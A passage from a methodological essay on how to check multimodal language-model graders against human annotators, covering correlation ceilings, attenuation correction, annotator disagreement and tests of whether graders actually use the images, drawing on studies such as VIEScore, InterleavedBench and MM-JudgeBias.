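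GPT-4o was close to the human figure on two of the three editing tasks, and further behind on plain text-to-image generation. Its two largest deficits, 0.15 and 0.18, are on the tasks where it had to compare three images, and only one of those is an editing task. Ku and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble with several images at once, which seems to explain GPT-4o's results better than their division into generation and editing. That division fits the older GPT-4V better, since it did badly on two of the editing tasks, at 0.25 and 0.15.

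Two further experiments are consistent with this. Adding an example image with its scores to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of perceptual quality from 0.34 to 0.12, and the models' explanations indicate that they confused the example with the image they were rating. Leaving the input images out of the quality prompt raised GPT-4V's correlation from 0.23 to 0.43 for images edited by text instruction and from 0.07 to 0.30 for images combining two subjects.

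M²RAG avoids this weakness because each of its prompts contains one image and describes its examples in words. As a result, none of its three image criteria can detect a problem between images. If an answer illustrated two different folds with nearly identical diagrams, each diagram could still get a high score.

### Problems with the VIEScore averages

The averages in *VIEScore* appear to contain a calculation error. Ku and colleagues write that they averaged correlations with Fisher's transformation, which requires converting each ρ to the z scale, averaging the results, and converting the average back. Their figures instead match the result of skipping the first step. For text-to-image generation, the human-human correlations for the five systems have a plain average of 0.504, and applying only the final conversion gives the published figure of 0.465. The human figures for the other six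 tasks follow the same pattern.

The averages over all seven tasks seem to have gone through the extra conversion twice. Undoing both conversions gives 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for the human raters, instead of 0.40 and 0.45. The order of the tasks stays the same, but the gap between GPT-4o and the human raters grows from 0.05 to 0.08. The gap was already widest on the task of combining two subjects, where it grows from 0.18 to 0.24. GPT-4o still comes fairly close to the human figure on most tasks, but the corrected figures support the description "on par" less well.

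The comparison may also favour the grader because it uses an average of human ratings. Ku and colleagues say they chose their scale because of the values that an average of three human ratings can take, which suggests that they compared GPT-4o with that average. The human-human figure, however, measures agreement between individuals. An average of three ratings is steadier than a single rating, so GPT-4o would have had the easier test. M²RAG's comparison is fairer because it compares both the grader and the annotators with one annotator at a time.

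Ku and colleagues handled refusals and badly formatted replies differently, and both choices are defensible. GPT-4V declined to rate some images that resembled real people, and they dropped those cases, so the results leave open how well it would grade photographs of people, which are common in web pages. When a model's reply was in the wrong format, they filled in a random score, which counts the failure against the grader by lowering the correlation.

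Agreement between human annotators can vary widely depending on which system produced the images. For editing by text instruction, the human-human ρ on the same benchmark was 0.66 for 179 images from InstructPix2Pix but only 0.15 for 179 images from Text2Live. Range restriction may be the cause: if nearly all of Text2Live's edits failed, their ratings would vary little, which lowers the correlation. This is another reason to want to know which systems supplied the samples in M²RAG.

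Ku and colleagues computed ρ separately for each system, while M²RAG presumably pooled its 200 samples, so the two studies' values are not directly comparable. GPT-4o's higher ρ in M²RAG (0.56, against 0.40 in Ku and colleagues' study) is therefore not evidence that it judges web images better than generated ones.

Checking criteria one by one may not show how well a model agrees with humans on the overall score. On the task of putting a given subject into an existing image, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters almost equalled the agreement between humans on consistency (0.48 against 0.49) and exceeded it on perceptual quality (0.37 against 0.30). On the overall score, it reached only 0.33, compared with 0.47 between humans. M²RAG's overall score is a simple average, which should be less fragile than a product that becomes zero if any part is zero, but the same problem could occur there.

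### InterleavedBench

Liu and colleagues checked their GPT-4o grader on whole answers, so their study is closer in subject to M²RAG than *VIEScore* is. Their benchmark, InterleavedBench, contains tasks such as continuing a set of illustrated instructions or a picture story. They collected answers to 100 tasks from each of four systems, 400 in total. Two graduate students with experience in the field independently rated each answer from 0 to 3 on five criteria, while GPT-4o used a scale from 0 to 5.

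Two of the criteria have names similar to those in M²RAG but different meanings. Image coherence here means the pictures in an answer are consistent with each other, for example, a character looks the same in each. Helpfulness means the whole answer follows the instructions and gives the information needed for the task. Text-image coherence is the criterion closest to M²RAG's coherence.

GPT-4o's correlation with the human ratings was 0.72 for text quality, 0.57 for helpfulness, 0.43 for image coherence, 0.40 for text-image coherence and 0.30 for perceptual quality. The correlations were lowest on the criteria that depend most on the images. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, an open-weights model, reached 0.32 on perceptual quality, slightly above GPT-4o, but only 0.06 on text quality.

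These correlations come from the tasks that begin with some text and images and have a reference answer, because most of the older metrics in the comparison need one. Those tasks make up a little over half the benchmark, so the correlations are probably based on about 230 of the 400 answers. They don't cover tasks that start from a written instruction alone, such as composing an illustrated report.

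The choice of systems probably also explains much of the 0.72 correlation for text quality. The annotators gave two systems average text scores of 1.23 and 1.35 out of 3, and the other two 2.49 and 2.59. A grader that could only tell the weak pair from the strong pair would still reach a pooled ρ of about 0.75, ignoring ties, if the annotators rated every answer from the strong pair above every answer from the weak pair. Real ratings overlap more than that, so GPT-4o presumably noticed some differences between answers of similar quality. A clear gap between systems doesn't guarantee a high correlation, since the annotators' scores for text-image coherence differed by about a point between the same pairs, and the correlation was only 0.40.

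Liu and colleagues measured agreement between the two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which counts exact matches and corrects for chance. They do not report a human-human ρ, so GPT-4o's correlations cannot be compared with human agreement on the same scale. The kappa values are also in doubt because they differ between the preprint and the published version.

| Criterion | GPT-4o's ρ with humans | Human-human kappa, preprint | Human-human kappa, published |
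|---|---|---|---|
| Text quality | 0.72 | 0.489 | 0.689 |
| Perceptual quality | 0.30 | 0.306 | 0.606 |
| Image coherence | 0.43 | 0.320 | 0.620 |
| Text-image coherence | 0.40 | 0.427 | 0.627 |
| Helpfulness | 0.57 | 0.519 | 0.619 |
| Average as stated | – | 0.412 | 0.612 |

Every value rose by exactly 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 between the preprint and the published paper, while the last two digits stayed the same. The preprint's average is correct, but the published paper reports an average of 0.612 when its five values average 0.632. The systems' average human ratings and GPT-4o's correlations are identical in both versions, and the published paper gives no reason for the change. Liu and colleagues say in the preprint that agreement was not especially high, but in the published version they call it reasonably good. Relying on the higher figures would be unwise without an explanation or the original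 ratings.

The interpretation of GPT-4o's low score on perceptual quality depends on whether one uses the preprint's kappa values or the published ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o could not yet detect visual flaws reliably. That is plausible, but in the preprint the annotators also agreed least on perceptual quality, and the criteria rank in roughly the same order by kappa as by GPT-4o's correlations. If the preprint's figures are right, the low score is partly due to the two annotators having different ideas of what looks natural. If the published figures are right, the annotators agreed about equally well on four of the five criteria, and the low score would be mainly due to GPT-4o.

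### Newer graders

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer graders have since overtaken it. Current models would probably agree more closely with annotators on the tasks where GPT-4o fell behind, especially those with several images. But the 2026 checks on videos and data visualisations, such as *FVScore* and *DV-World*, don't use M²RAG's criteria or its kind of item.

Repeating the M²RAG check with a new model would be cheap. It takes 1,800 scores (200 images, three criteria and three runs), which would have cost less than $9 with GPT-4o. If researchers publish the human ratings for each image, others can test later graders against the same annotators.

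## Why human-human agreement is the yardstick but not the ceiling

On coherence in M²RAG, GPT-4o's average ρ with the annotators was 0.52, and the annotators' average ρ with each other was 0.51. Errors in the annotators' ratings limit how strongly any grader can correlate with them. Under a simple model of ratings, the 0.51 gives an estimate of that limit, which is the correlation a flawless grader would have reached.

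### Ratings as signal plus error

Charles Spearman, who gave his name to the rank correlation, worked out the effect of errors on correlations in 1904. His approach treats each rating as a sum of two parts:

rating = shared signal + error

The shared signal is what the annotators' ratings have in common. The error is the part specific to one annotator's rating of one image, caused by something like a lapse of attention or a misread sentence. The simplest version assumes that errors are unrelated to the signal and to each other, and that their typical size is the same for all annotators.

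The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that comes from the signal. Under these assumptions, it equals r, the correlation between two annotators' ratings, because only the signal makes those ratings rise and fall together. For coherence in M²RAG, about 51% of the variation in an annotator's ratings would be signal and 49% error.

Both annotators' errors lower the correlation r between their ratings, each by the same factor. Since r is the product of these two equal factors, each factor is √r. An annotator's ratings correlate with the signal at √0.51, or about 0.71, because only one set of errors is involved.

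A perfect grader, whose scores match the signal exactly, would correlate with each annotator at 0.71. It could not do better, because nobody can predict the annotators' errors. Human annotators correlate with each other at 0.51, well below that limit, so a grader can exceed human-human agreement. Under this statistical model, it does so if it follows the signal more closely than a typical annotator does.

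The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same weakening of correlations and notes that more observations do not remove it. With 20,000 images instead of 200, Ma and colleagues would have measured GPT-4o's correlation more precisely, but a perfect grader's correlation would still have been 0.71.

### One annotator or a panel

By the same reasoning, we can estimate how closely GPT-4o follows the signal by dividing its correlation with the annotators by √r, which gives 0.52/0.71 = 0.73. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation, because errors attenuate (weaken) a correlation. The full correction also divides by the square root of the grader's own reliability. This estimate omits that step because researchers have to use the scores GPT-4o actually gives, which vary randomly between runs.

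By this estimate, GPT-4o follows the signal about as well as one annotator does (0.73 against 0.71). Three annotators together do better, because their errors partly cancel when researchers average their ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k annotators:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three annotators and r = 0.51, this is 1.53/2.02 = 0.76. The average of their ratings therefore correlates with the signal at √0.76, or 0.87. The table gives these estimates for all three M²RAG criteria.

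| Criterion | One annotator and the signal | GPT-4o and the signal | Average of three annotators and the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Reference | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

Equal correlations in M²RAG therefore mean that GPT-4o is about as good as one annotator, but not as good as the panel of three. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for the number of annotators who would match the grader gives about 1.1 for coherence, 1.3 for helpfulness and 1.0 for reference.

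A grader as good as the three-person average would have had a correlation of about 0.62 with single annotators on coherence. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.52, and the gap is larger than the margin of error of roughly 0.07. A study that would otherwise have paid one person to rate each image probably loses little accuracy by using GPT-4o, but one that would have averaged three people's ratings loses quite a lot.

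Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, relays cautions that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones, are unsuitable for significance tests, and are no substitute for precise measurement. GPT-4o's corrected correlation of 0.73 is an estimate of its agreement with ratings that nobody has collected, so it should not appear next to another study's raw correlation.

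### How much the assumptions matter

The easiest assumption to drop is that all annotators are equally correlated with the signal. With three annotators, the square of one annotator's correlation with the signal equals the product of that person's correlations with the other two, divided by the correlation between those two. Ma and colleagues report that the lowest correlation between two annotators on coherence was 0.46 and the highest was 0.55. Since the average was 0.51, the remaining correlation must have been about 0.52. The annotators' estimated correlations with the signal are then 0.66, 0.70 and 0.79. GPT-4o's estimated correlation stays at 0.73, higher than two of the annotators' and lower than the third's, although 200 images are too few to be sure of that order.

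The formulas are exact for Pearson's r but not for Spearman's ρ. The difference is tiny if the scores are roughly normally distributed. Converting the M²RAG figures to Pearson's r, applying the correction and converting back gives 0.72 instead of 0.73 for GPT-4o and leaves the figure for one annotator at 0.71. Many tied scores could make the difference larger.

The assumption that errors are independent is a more serious problem. If all the annotators overrate attractive photographs, that habit becomes part of the signal because their ratings share it. The signal is therefore only what these annotators agree on, which may differ from what makes an image good. A grader can also share errors with some annotators or repeat its own errors across many images, and either can make a figure of 0.73 misleading in ways that the correlation does not reveal.

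### Comparisons that flatter the grader

Studies often compare a grader with the average of several annotators' ratings. This is sensible because the average is closer to the signal, but it also raises the grader's correlation. The table shows the model's predictions for coherence in M²RAG, where "one annotator" is someone whose ratings are not in the average.

| Compared with | One annotator | GPT-4o | A perfect grader |
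|---|---|---|---|
| A single annotator | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| The average of two annotators | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| The average of three annotators | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o's lead over one annotator is 0.01 in every row. Comparing its 0.63 agreement with the three-person average to the 0.51 agreement between single annotators would make GPT-4o seem far better than people. A fair check with three annotators leaves out one at a time and compares both that person and the grader with the average of the other two. The expected agreement is then 0.59 for the annotator and 0.60 for GPT-4o.

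*VIEScore* may also have compared the model with the average of three raters, but humans with each other individually. If so, its corrected figure of 0.46 for GPT-4o corresponds to only about 0.38 with single raters, compared with 0.54 between humans. GPT-4o would then have been much further behind people than the published results suggest.

In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated figures from computer science papers from 1 to 10 on criteria such as clarity and consistency with the caption. At least three annotators rated each of the 1,200 figures in the main test. The best grader, which made three separate calls to GPT-5.6-Sol for each figure, came within one point of the average human rating on 93.4% of figures. Two annotators came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. Deng and colleagues warn that the two rates measure different things and do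 not show that the grader is superhuman.

The signal-plus-error model explains much of the gap. Suppose each annotator's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two annotators' scores then has a standard deviation of 1.41, because both contribute errors. The difference between a perfect grader's score and the average of three annotators' scores has a standard deviation of only 0.58. A grader could therefore make considerable errors and still be closer to the average than two annotators are to each other.

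Deng and colleagues also tested a baseline that gives every figure the same score, 8.13. It came within one point of the average rating on 87.9% of figures. Its average error was 0.565 points, smaller than the 0.70 points by which an annotator differed from the other annotators on average. Most published figures are fairly good, so their average ratings cluster around 8, and a guess of about 8 is rarely far off. The best grader's average error was 0.418 points, which is better than the baseline's, but by much less than a reader would expect from 93.4%.

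Rank correlation does not reward a fixed score in this way. The best grader's ρ with the average ratings was 0.598. Deng and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 among annotators instead of a ρ. If that were the correlation between two annotators, a fourth annotator's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of three others, so this grader also looks roughly as good as one more annotator. It may be somewhat worse, because alpha is lower when some annotators are more generous than others, so the correlation between annotators could be above 0.51.

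### Is human agreement an upper bound?

Researchers often describe agreement between humans as the most that a model can achieve. Ku and colleagues expected the correlation between human raters to be the highest in their study, and it mostly was, with small exceptions. When rating how well images followed a text prompt, GPT-4o with an example in its instructions reached a correlation of 0.512, compared with 0.504 between humans. When rating edits to a marked area of an image, it reached 0.542 without an example, compared with 0.539 between humans. Differences this small could easily be chance, but larger ones would not be surprising under the model.

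Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators sets an upper bound on a model's performance. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes, each with some randomness. A simple statistical model was trained on 1,000 of their labels, then compared with the annotators on 100 new items. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines the share of an annotator's positive labels that the model finds with the share of the model's positive labels that match the annotator's. The model averaged 0.67 with the annotators, who averaged 0.58 with each other. The model scored higher because it had learned the pattern behind the labels without copying the randomness.

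In 46 of 54 variations of the set-up, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Giving the annotators different thresholds for a positive label helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In the other eight variations, the annotators used information that the model didn't have, and in seven of those the model's predictions were also partly random.

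These results show that a model can exceed human-human agreement, but they don't show that any given grader will. The simulated model had learned from the same annotators whose labels it had to match, whereas GPT-4o in M²RAG worked only from written criteria. A grader that misses image details is also like the losing models, because the annotators can use details that it can't.

Human agreement still helped to predict the model's performance in the simulations, with a correlation of 0.48 across the first set of runs. Richie and colleagues suggest this is one reason people mistake human agreement for a ceiling. James follows them in advising against treating agreement as a hard limit, and recommends a separate measure of reliability for averaged ratings.

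In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate an upper bound with a more elaborate method. They compared 11 language models with annotators' combined ratings on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human annotations of text. To estimate the best possible result, they drew one annotator's rating at random for each item, correlated these ratings with the combined ones, and averaged the correlation over 1,000 draws.

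This bound is flawed because each annotator's rating is also part of the combined rating. With three annotators and r = 0.51, the model predicts a correlation of 0.82 between an annotator and an average that includes that annotator's ratings. The predicted correlation for an outside annotator is only 0.62, so 0.82 is too demanding as a test of whether a grader is as good as a person. It isn't an upper bound either, because a perfect grader would reach 0.87.

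When ratings are very noisy, the bound can be impossible to reach. Three annotators who rated at random would each correlate with the average of all three at √(1/3), or 0.58. For Topical Chat, a set of chatbot conversations in JUDGE-BENCH, the bound is 0.56 and Krippendorff's alpha among the three annotators is 0.08. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.26 there is less than half the bound, but if the annotators' correlation with one another is anywhere near 0.08, even a perfect grader would reach only about 0.45.

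On a set of 52 recipes, GPT-4o reached 0.78, above the bound of 0.65. Bavaresco and colleagues accept that models may exceed the bounds and attribute this to errors in estimating them. Those errors may be part of the reason, but a good grader can exceed even an exactly estimated bound, because the bound includes the errors of a single annotator.

Bavaresco and colleagues took their method from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) uses a similar calculation for a different purpose. It compares computational models of the brain with measurements from several people, one person at a time, and averages the correlations. The average of all the measurements gives a true upper limit here, since no model can have a higher average correlation with the same people. Comparing each person with the average of the others gives a lower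 estimate. The result for the correct model should lie between the two.

M²RAG also compares its grader with one person at a time, so this method suits it better than it suits JUDGE-BENCH. For coherence, the signal-plus-error model gives a lower estimate of 0.59 and an upper limit of 0.82, and the perfect grader's 0.71 lies between them. GPT-4o's 0.52 is below the range, so by Nili and colleagues' rule, researchers should look for a better model. A grader that reached the range could still have faults, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that it would take more data to reveal them.

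When a grader is compared with an average rating, a better ceiling is the square root of that average's reliability. Even a perfect grader falls short of 1 because the average still contains errors. For the three-person average on coherence, that ceiling would be 0.87. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* uses a ceiling of this kind, estimated by splitting the participants into random halves. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) similarly argues that combined human labels are not the truth, and that a model's accuracy against them can serve as a lower bound on its real accuracy.

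Annotator reliability limits how well a grader can score, but the limit is higher than the agreement between two annotators. Much of the dispute over upper bounds comes from using the same word for the baseline (0.51) and the ceiling (0.71).

### Agreement across 14 annotation tasks

If noisy annotators lower everyone's scores, a grader's agreement with people should rise and fall with the agreement among people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found this pattern in political science. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text discusses taxes, from 14 published studies. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled 100 texts per study using the same written instructions. The researchers did not train together or discuss difficult cases, so trained annotators would probably have agreed more.

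The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over studies. The range for the models leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest of them.

| Tasks | Between people | Between a model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

On the seven harder tasks, all 12 of these models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The signal-plus-error model predicts this result for graders that follow the signal at least as well as one person does.

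The way the tasks were sorted probably exaggerates the effect. Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks by human agreement on these same texts, so tasks where people happened to agree unusually little were more likely to end up in the lower group. That chance variation would lower the models' agreement with people less. The opposite would happen in the higher group, where people do look slightly better than most of the models. Averaged over all 14 tasks, the models and people are probably close to equal.

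Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagree with people more often on texts where people disagree with each other. They held out one person's labels and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the higher group, the models matched the held-out person on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed, but on only 66% of those where they disagreed. If everyone made random mistakes at the same rate on every text, these percentages would be about equal, so some texts must be harder or more ambiguous than others. The formulas for √r and for averages still hold, because they depend only on the average size of the errors.

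It is less clear whether those texts are ambiguous or merely difficult. Nakamura and colleagues favour ambiguity, and their best evidence comes from a task about the domestic politics of a country's adversary. After they rewrote its instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had labelled the same texts before and wrote the new rules themselves, which may account for some of the rise. But most of the recent models also agreed with them more under the new instructions, and the models had only the written rules to go on.

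Unclear instructions, such as the missing criteria for scores within a band, may have lowered agreement in M²RAG as well. Clearer instructions would raise both the baseline and the ceiling, so a later grader that reached a ρ of 0.65 with them might be no better than GPT-4o was at 0.52.

### When annotators disagree for good reasons

So far, every difference between annotators has counted as error. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects to this because it assumes each item has one correct label. Two people can understand the instructions, look carefully at the same image, and still give different ratings that are both reasonable.

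Annotators in *SciFigQual-Bench* agreed least on whether captions match their figures, with only 52.5% of pairs within one point. In the cases Deng and colleagues examined, captions for the hardest figures more often left something out than contradicted the figure. How much a caption should spell out depends on what the reader already knows, so some of that disagreement is probably a difference of view.

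Annotators can disagree about helpfulness, especially, without either being wrong. An experienced folder of paper airplanes may find a diagram with the standard origami arrows and dashed lines ideal, while a beginner may find it baffling and prefer a photograph of someone's hands. Coherence and reference leave less room for such disagreement, since whether the text mentions an image depends little on who is reading.

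Suppose half of all annotators are beginners and half are experienced. Ratings from two annotators in the same group correlate at 0.8, and ratings from two in different groups correlate at 0.2, so randomly chosen pairs average 0.5, close to the M²RAG figures. Only 20% of the variation in ratings is error, and another 30% is a stable difference between the groups, but the simple model would count all 50% as error. The table compares two flawless graders, one that follows the average opinion of the two groups and one that follows only the beginners' shared opinion.

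| Grader follows | ρ with beginners | ρ with experienced folders | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Beginners' opinion | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Reporting only the average would favor the grader that follows average opinion, which would be the wrong choice for a website that teaches beginners. Reporting the correlation with each annotator or group would reveal the difference. M²RAG's annotators don't split this sharply, since their correlations on helpfulness range from 0.47 to 0.61, but three people can't represent every kind of reader.

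Researchers can partly separate error from difference of view by having annotators rate some of the images again a few weeks later. An annotator who often contradicts their own earlier ratings is making errors. If annotators mostly repeat their own ratings but still disagree with each other, they probably have different views of what helps, and averaging ratings from more annotators will not remove the disagreement. Researchers then have to decide whose view the grader should follow and choose annotators from that group.

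## How equal correlations can hide different errors

Spearman's ρ reduces all the differences between two rankings to one number, so very different mistakes can produce the same value. Suppose eight images have a known correct order for helpfulness, with 8 as the best rank. Image H, an attractive photo of the finished paper airplane beside the instructions for the third fold, belongs in last place.

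| Image | Correct rank | Annotator's rank | Grader's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The annotator's and the grader's rankings of the eight images both have a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.50 with the correct order. The annotator misplaces every image, but never by more than three ranks. The grader places seven images within one rank of their correct positions but ranks the worst image second best.

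Averaging several people's rankings will remove most of the annotator's mistakes if they come from haste or tiredness. But if the grader overrates every photo of a finished product, H will stay near the top even after a hundred runs. Annotators also have consistent biases, and graders vary somewhat between runs, so the two differ in degree.

Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet label each item in a language test 20 times, at a setting that encourages variation. The model's labels agreed with each other much more than human annotators' labels did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96 compared with 0.70. So when the model disagreed with people, it usually did so every time. A stricter comparison would have had each person label the same items twice, since people probably agree with themselves more than with each other.

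Equal agreement can also hide changes in which items a grader gets wrong. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) gave 13 graders 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kick the bucket". The graders had to choose one of four labels for how figurative each phrase was and ignore any picture beside the sentence. They matched the majority of annotators on 54.4% of items without a picture, 53.7% with a picture of the intended meaning, and 54.7% with a picture of the opposite meaning.

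Adding a picture changed about a fifth of the labels, although these figures suggest that the pictures had no effect. About as many labels must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of the changes come from ordinary sensitivity to the prompt, because deleting the instruction to ignore the picture changed 11.6% of labels on its own.

### Sorting items by how far annotators agree

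Elangovan and colleagues suspected that items on which people disagree make graders look better than they are. So they grouped items by how much the annotators agreed, and measured the grader's agreement with the annotators within each group.

One of the datasets was MNLI, which contains pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Five people labelled each of about 10,000 pairs. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the human labellers, and between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's label.

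| Pairs of sentences | Share of pairs | Between people | Grader and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The grader appears to match people overall, although it appears much better than them on the disputed pairs and clearly worse on the undisputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the apparent overall equality is largely an artifact of noisy labels.

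They found a similar pattern in SummEval, where three experts rated 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. For coherence (how well a summary is organised), alpha was 0.55 among the experts and 0.49 between their median rating and Mistral Large 2's. On the 12% of summaries where all three experts gave the same score, alpha between the model and the median was only 0.35. On the 21% where all three gave different scores, it was 0.55, compared with 0.19 among the experts.

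Spearman's ρ gives a different result for the same ratings. Mistral's ρ with the experts' median was 0.56 overall, 0.62 where the experts agreed and 0.57 where they all differed. The difference from alpha is probably because Mistral avoided the ends of the scale. It gave no summary a 1 and hardly any a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of them. This lowers alpha but mostly doesn't affect ρ. The experts also agreed most at the ends of the scale, where avoiding extreme scores causes the largest errors. A check that reports only ρ, like the one in M²RAG, could miss this kind of error entirely.

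Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a grader that labels at random. When the two simulated annotators disagreed on enough items, the random grader appeared to agree with the annotators better than they agreed with each other. For example, with yes-or-no labels, two annotators who disagree on 70% of items agree on 30%, while a coin toss matches each of them on 50% on average.

### A fair comparison on the clear items

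However, two annotators who both tossed coins would disagree on about half of the items. A random grader can therefore beat human annotators on yes-or-no labels only if the annotators disagree with each other more often than chance, which is unlikely unless someone has selected items for disagreement. The simulation is a good warning about disputed subsets, but it doesn't show that a useless grader could pass an ordinary check. In M²RAG, the samples were random and the annotators' average ρ was above 0.5, whereas a random grader's would have been close to zero.

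Selection also distorts the comparison on undisputed items. When items are chosen because all five annotators agreed, their agreement is 1.00 by construction. A sixth annotator would sometimes disagree with them, through carelessness or for a good reason, so the grader should be judged by whether it disagrees more often than a sixth annotator would.

The MNLI figures are detailed enough to estimate how often one annotator agrees with the others on clear items. Suppose a pair counts as clear when the first four of the five annotators agree, and the fifth is then compared with them. All five agreed on 58% of pairs. On another 25%, one person dissented, and on average that person is the fifth annotator in one case out of five, or 5% of all pairs. The first four therefore agree on 63% of pairs, and the fifth agrees with them on 58/63 of those, or 92%.

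The grader matched the majority on 89% of the pairs where all five people agreed and 78% of those with one dissenter, which works out to about 88% for the group that the four annotators define. The fair comparison is therefore 88% for the grader and 92% for a person, instead of 89% and 100%. This removes most of the gap, but the grader still contradicts a clear consensus about one and a half times as often as a person does.

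Elangovan and colleagues compare the grader with a single annotator. But in the unanimous groups of their published tables, the grader's agreement with that annotator always equals its agreement with the majority or median. They apparently included that annotator's ratings when forming the groups, so these comparisons don't solve the problem.

The same test would work on the M²RAG ratings. Researchers could select the images on which two annotators gave similar scores, compare GPT-4o and the third annotator with those two, and repeat this with each annotator as the third. If GPT-4o agreed with the two clearly less than the third annotator did, it would be making mistakes that people rarely make, despite its equal average correlation.

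### Grading from the text alone

Multimodal graders can also score an image mainly from the words around it, a mistake that text graders can't make. If a paragraph ends with "the diagram below shows how to make the third fold", a grader could guess that the image is relevant and helpful without using it. The guess would often be right, because most systems choose images that roughly suit the text.

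Three controls can reveal this. Researchers can replace the image with a blank one, swap it for an image from an unrelated answer, or change one detail so that the image and text no longer match. The first two should bring the scores close to zero. The third is harder. For folding instructions, a good version would be to swap the diagrams of two different folds, which would keep the subject and drawing style the same but put each diagram next to the wrong step.

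*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) ran the first two controls on 26 models. Each model scored a written response to a question about an image from 1 to 10, then scored it again after one part of the input had changed. The table shows the drop in score as a percentage of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5, which is 4 of a possible 8 points, counts as 50%. Increases count as zero, so random variation alone produces a small positive figure.

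| Grader | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 16% | 99% |
| Average of all models | 29% | 52% | 98% |

Nearly all the graders penalised a response to the wrong question, but many gave high scores to responses about an image they couldn't see. General ability doesn't explain the differences well, since GPT-5.1 was a strong model but did badly. When Lee and colleagues removed both the question and the image, the scores GPT-5.1 gave fell by only 20% of the maximum possible drop.

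Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three models with an option to abstain, because a grader shown a black image may have no sensible score to give. The models abstained on 6.5% to 26.1% of samples, and their overall results on the rest changed little. Excluding the abstentions slightly understates the graders' performance, since abstaining is the right response to a missing image, but they still scored most of the altered samples. Telling the models to inspect the question, image and response separately helped two of them modestly and made almost no difference to the third.

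These results may not carry over directly to M²RAG. The grader in M²RAG scores the image itself, so it has more reason to use the image than a grader in Lee and colleagues' test, where the image is evidence for judging a text. GPT-4o was also not among the 26 models. One could test this by having GPT-4o score the 200 samples again without the images and computing ρ with the annotators' scores. If ρ for coherence were 0.45, for example, the images would have added little to the published 0.52.

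No study seems to have measured these errors on M²RAG's three criteria, so any ranking of the criteria by risk is an inference. Reference is probably the criterion that graders are most likely to score from the text alone, because they can see phrases such as "as the photo shows" without looking at the image. A grader would still need the image to tell whether the text describes it correctly, and swapping the images would test whether the grader uses it.

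### Details that graders miss

A grader can use the image and still misread it. Ku and colleagues found that models often missed small edits, such as a change to one patch of an image, and treated the original and edited versions as identical, even though people could see that the edit had succeeded. Ku and colleagues suggest that the models pick up an image's general content but overlook finer differences in colour and texture.

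Additional images lowered agreement with human raters. For example, GPT-4V's correlation with them on the quality of edited images fell from 0.43 to 0.23 when it also received the inputs to the edit. The human raters had those inputs too, and their correlation with each other was 0.51, so the extra inputs evidently impaired the model's grading but not theirs.

Some of these failures occur even when the grader can see the relevant detail in the image. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct responses to questions about images and made copies with a false visual detail, such as a wrong colour or number of objects. They counted an error when a grader scored the false copy at least as high as the original. They then asked the grader directly about the detail to check whether it could see it.

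| Grader | All errors | Couldn't identify the detail | Identified it when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

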